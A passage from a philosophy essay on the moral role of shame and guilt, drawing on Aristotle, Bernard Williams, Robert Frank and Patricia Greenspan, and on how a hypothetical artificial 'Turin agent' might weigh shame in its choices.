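### What shame can teach and secure

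Aristotle does not count shame as a virtue. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says it suits the young, who live by their feelings and make many mistakes that shame can prevent. Nobody praises an older person for being prone to shame, because he ought not to do anything shameful. According to *Moral Emotions*, Aristotle also thought that moral education includes learning when to feel each emotion and how strongly.

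A child who leaves the candy alone for fear of shame may therefore be learning to leave it alone because it belongs to Mary. This makes avoiding shame a good motive for a learner, provided the teachers have decent values. A child raised by thieves could learn to be ashamed of giving things back. The Turin agent cannot improve in this way, because the only rule that lets shame change its values makes it care less about them.

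Williams defends shame for adults too. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), a study of ancient Greek ethics, he argues that an ashamed person imagines how she would look to an "internalised other", who need not be an actual person but must be someone whose reactions she would respect. He therefore rejects the idea that shame is only a fear of what other people will say. Boo might imagine a grandmother she admires finding her with Mary's candy. The imagined grandmother shares enough of Boo's outlook for her disapproval to matter, but is separate enough to correct Boo when she makes excuses.

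A designer could give weight only to figures whose judgement the agent has reason to respect. This would be a better way to bring other people into a decision than the 2012 formula, which lets the fleet's wishes outweigh Agamemnon's own judgement. The agent could still be wrong, because people also admire gang leaders and corrupt kings. But if it cares what a respected figure would think, it wants to be someone that figure could respect, not just to avoid discomfort. A pill that removed the discomfort would not give it that.

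The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), defends moral emotions by pointing to their advantages. He argues that they commit people to honesty even when cheating would pay, and that honest people gain because others can often recognise them and choose them as partners. Suppose that in the simplified trust game Ann always recognises an honest Bob and trusts him, so he earns 10 dollars. A selfish Bob earns 14 dollars if she mistakes him for an honest one, and 5 if she recognises that he is selfish and stays out. Honesty then earns Bob more on average if Ann recognises selfish partners more than four times out of nine.

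Guilt can also benefit people when nobody recognises it. According to *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, someone who expects to feel guilty, and so does not exploit a group member, avoids the selfish treatment or punishment that would have followed. But a shrewd selfish person could foresee the retaliation and hold back without any guilt. Frank's argument also covers cases where no one would find out, but there it depends on signs of honesty that people cannot easily imitate. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) draws a similar conclusion about apologies, which work only if they are hard to fake, require some sacrifice, or both.

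If Bob had Elster's pill, he could take it as soon as Ann went in, and keep 14 dollars without feeling guilty. If Ann knew this, she would stay out. Bob therefore profits from his guilt only if he would refuse to get rid of it, and he has no reason to refuse if he sees guilt as merely a burden. Frank gives a good reason to want to be a person who feels guilt. But when such a person decides whether to share, thinking about the benefits of a good reputation would only weaken the commitment.

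### Shame without wrongdoing

Shame is a poor guide when people feel it about things that are not wrong. They may be ashamed of being ugly, or of a theft that somebody else committed. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* discusses people who feel guilty although they made no mistake. Some did what was morally best but harmed somebody as a side effect. Others belong to a group that did harm, or received a benefit that others did not, as survivors do. A person determined to avoid all such feelings might refuse a place in a lifeboat to avoid feeling guilty about surviving.

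One remedy would be to act only on feelings that people accept after reflection. Williams mentions a lapsed Catholic who feels guilty about missing Mass, even though he no longer believes he ought to go, and who wants the feeling eventually to mean nothing to him. Someone horrified at the idea of shooting a prisoner differs because he stands by that horror in general, and others want him to. Williams therefore rejects the advice to set moral feelings aside whenever they conflict with a calculation. But reflection may not help a person whose considered standards are bad.

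Even fitting shame may not lead to the best choice. Killing a man is horrible, and someone who does it to save several others may rightly feel terrible. Suppose killers are threatening a group of people, and a Turin agent has to decide whether to shoot one man to save them. Not killing has a priority of 9. If shooting takes one action and cannot fail, it scores −9. Refusing scores 0 if the designer lists no effects for it, as with walking past the robbery. Nobody is dead yet, so the agent also expects no pride for saving lives. It therefore refuses, however many people the killers threaten.

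A utilitarian would call that a defect. Williams answers that nobody can have deep loyalties and affections and also act in every case as utilitarianism requires, because how people think shapes what kind of people they are. He would prefer a world in which some people occasionally misjudge what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

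His answer is less convincing for an artificial agent, since a designer could program it to give strong weight against killing and also to consider the number of victims. The fault would then lie in the values and effects the designer listed, whether or not the agent called the result shame.

### When every choice leaves some guilt

In a dilemma, avoiding shame cannot be the whole reason for a choice, because every option brings some shame. Agamemnon expects to feel ashamed even if he rescues his daughter, which is the better plan by his own values. One could argue that this shame is a mistake, because he does nothing wrong if he does the best he can. On this view, he should feel at most regret that he had to choose, which a bystander could feel too.

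Williams took the opposite view in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). He argued that a person can give up one of two conflicting beliefs when it turns out to be false, but acting on one of two conflicting obligations, as Agamemnon does, does not show that the other was never an obligation. The other keeps some force, and a decent person feels this. In later work he described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People try to console the driver, but they would think it strange if he felt only what a spectator feels.

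In *Practical Guilt* (1995), Patricia Greenspan argues that guilt, and not just regret, can be appropriate in such cases even if the person is not to blame, because an emotion can be warranted without a matching belief that one is at fault. Her opponents would say that guilt without fault is unfair to the person who feels it.

Wallace's case suggests that both sides are partly right. By his own priorities, he does better to hand over the key, but he still deceives his uncle George, who loses a rose. His guilt about this seems fitting, and if he dismissed it as an error, he might overlook that he has something to explain and perhaps a rose to replace. He has less reason to be ashamed of himself, and condemning himself as a bad nephew seems unwarranted, since refusing would have meant failing his cousin.

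The Turin agent's single quantity cannot represent this difference, but the agent does record shame after making the better choice. A designer could use that record to give the agent a goal of making amends, without treating the shame as evidence that it chose badly.

Fitting guilt can still be too strong or last too long. Kern (2023) reports in *Placebos reduce feelings of guilt* that researchers at the University of Basel reduced people's guilt with placebos, even when people knew they were taking placebos. The finding might help people whose guilt is out of proportion. The lorry driver would have good reason to accept such help if he still could not sleep years after the accident, as long as it did not make him drive less carefully.
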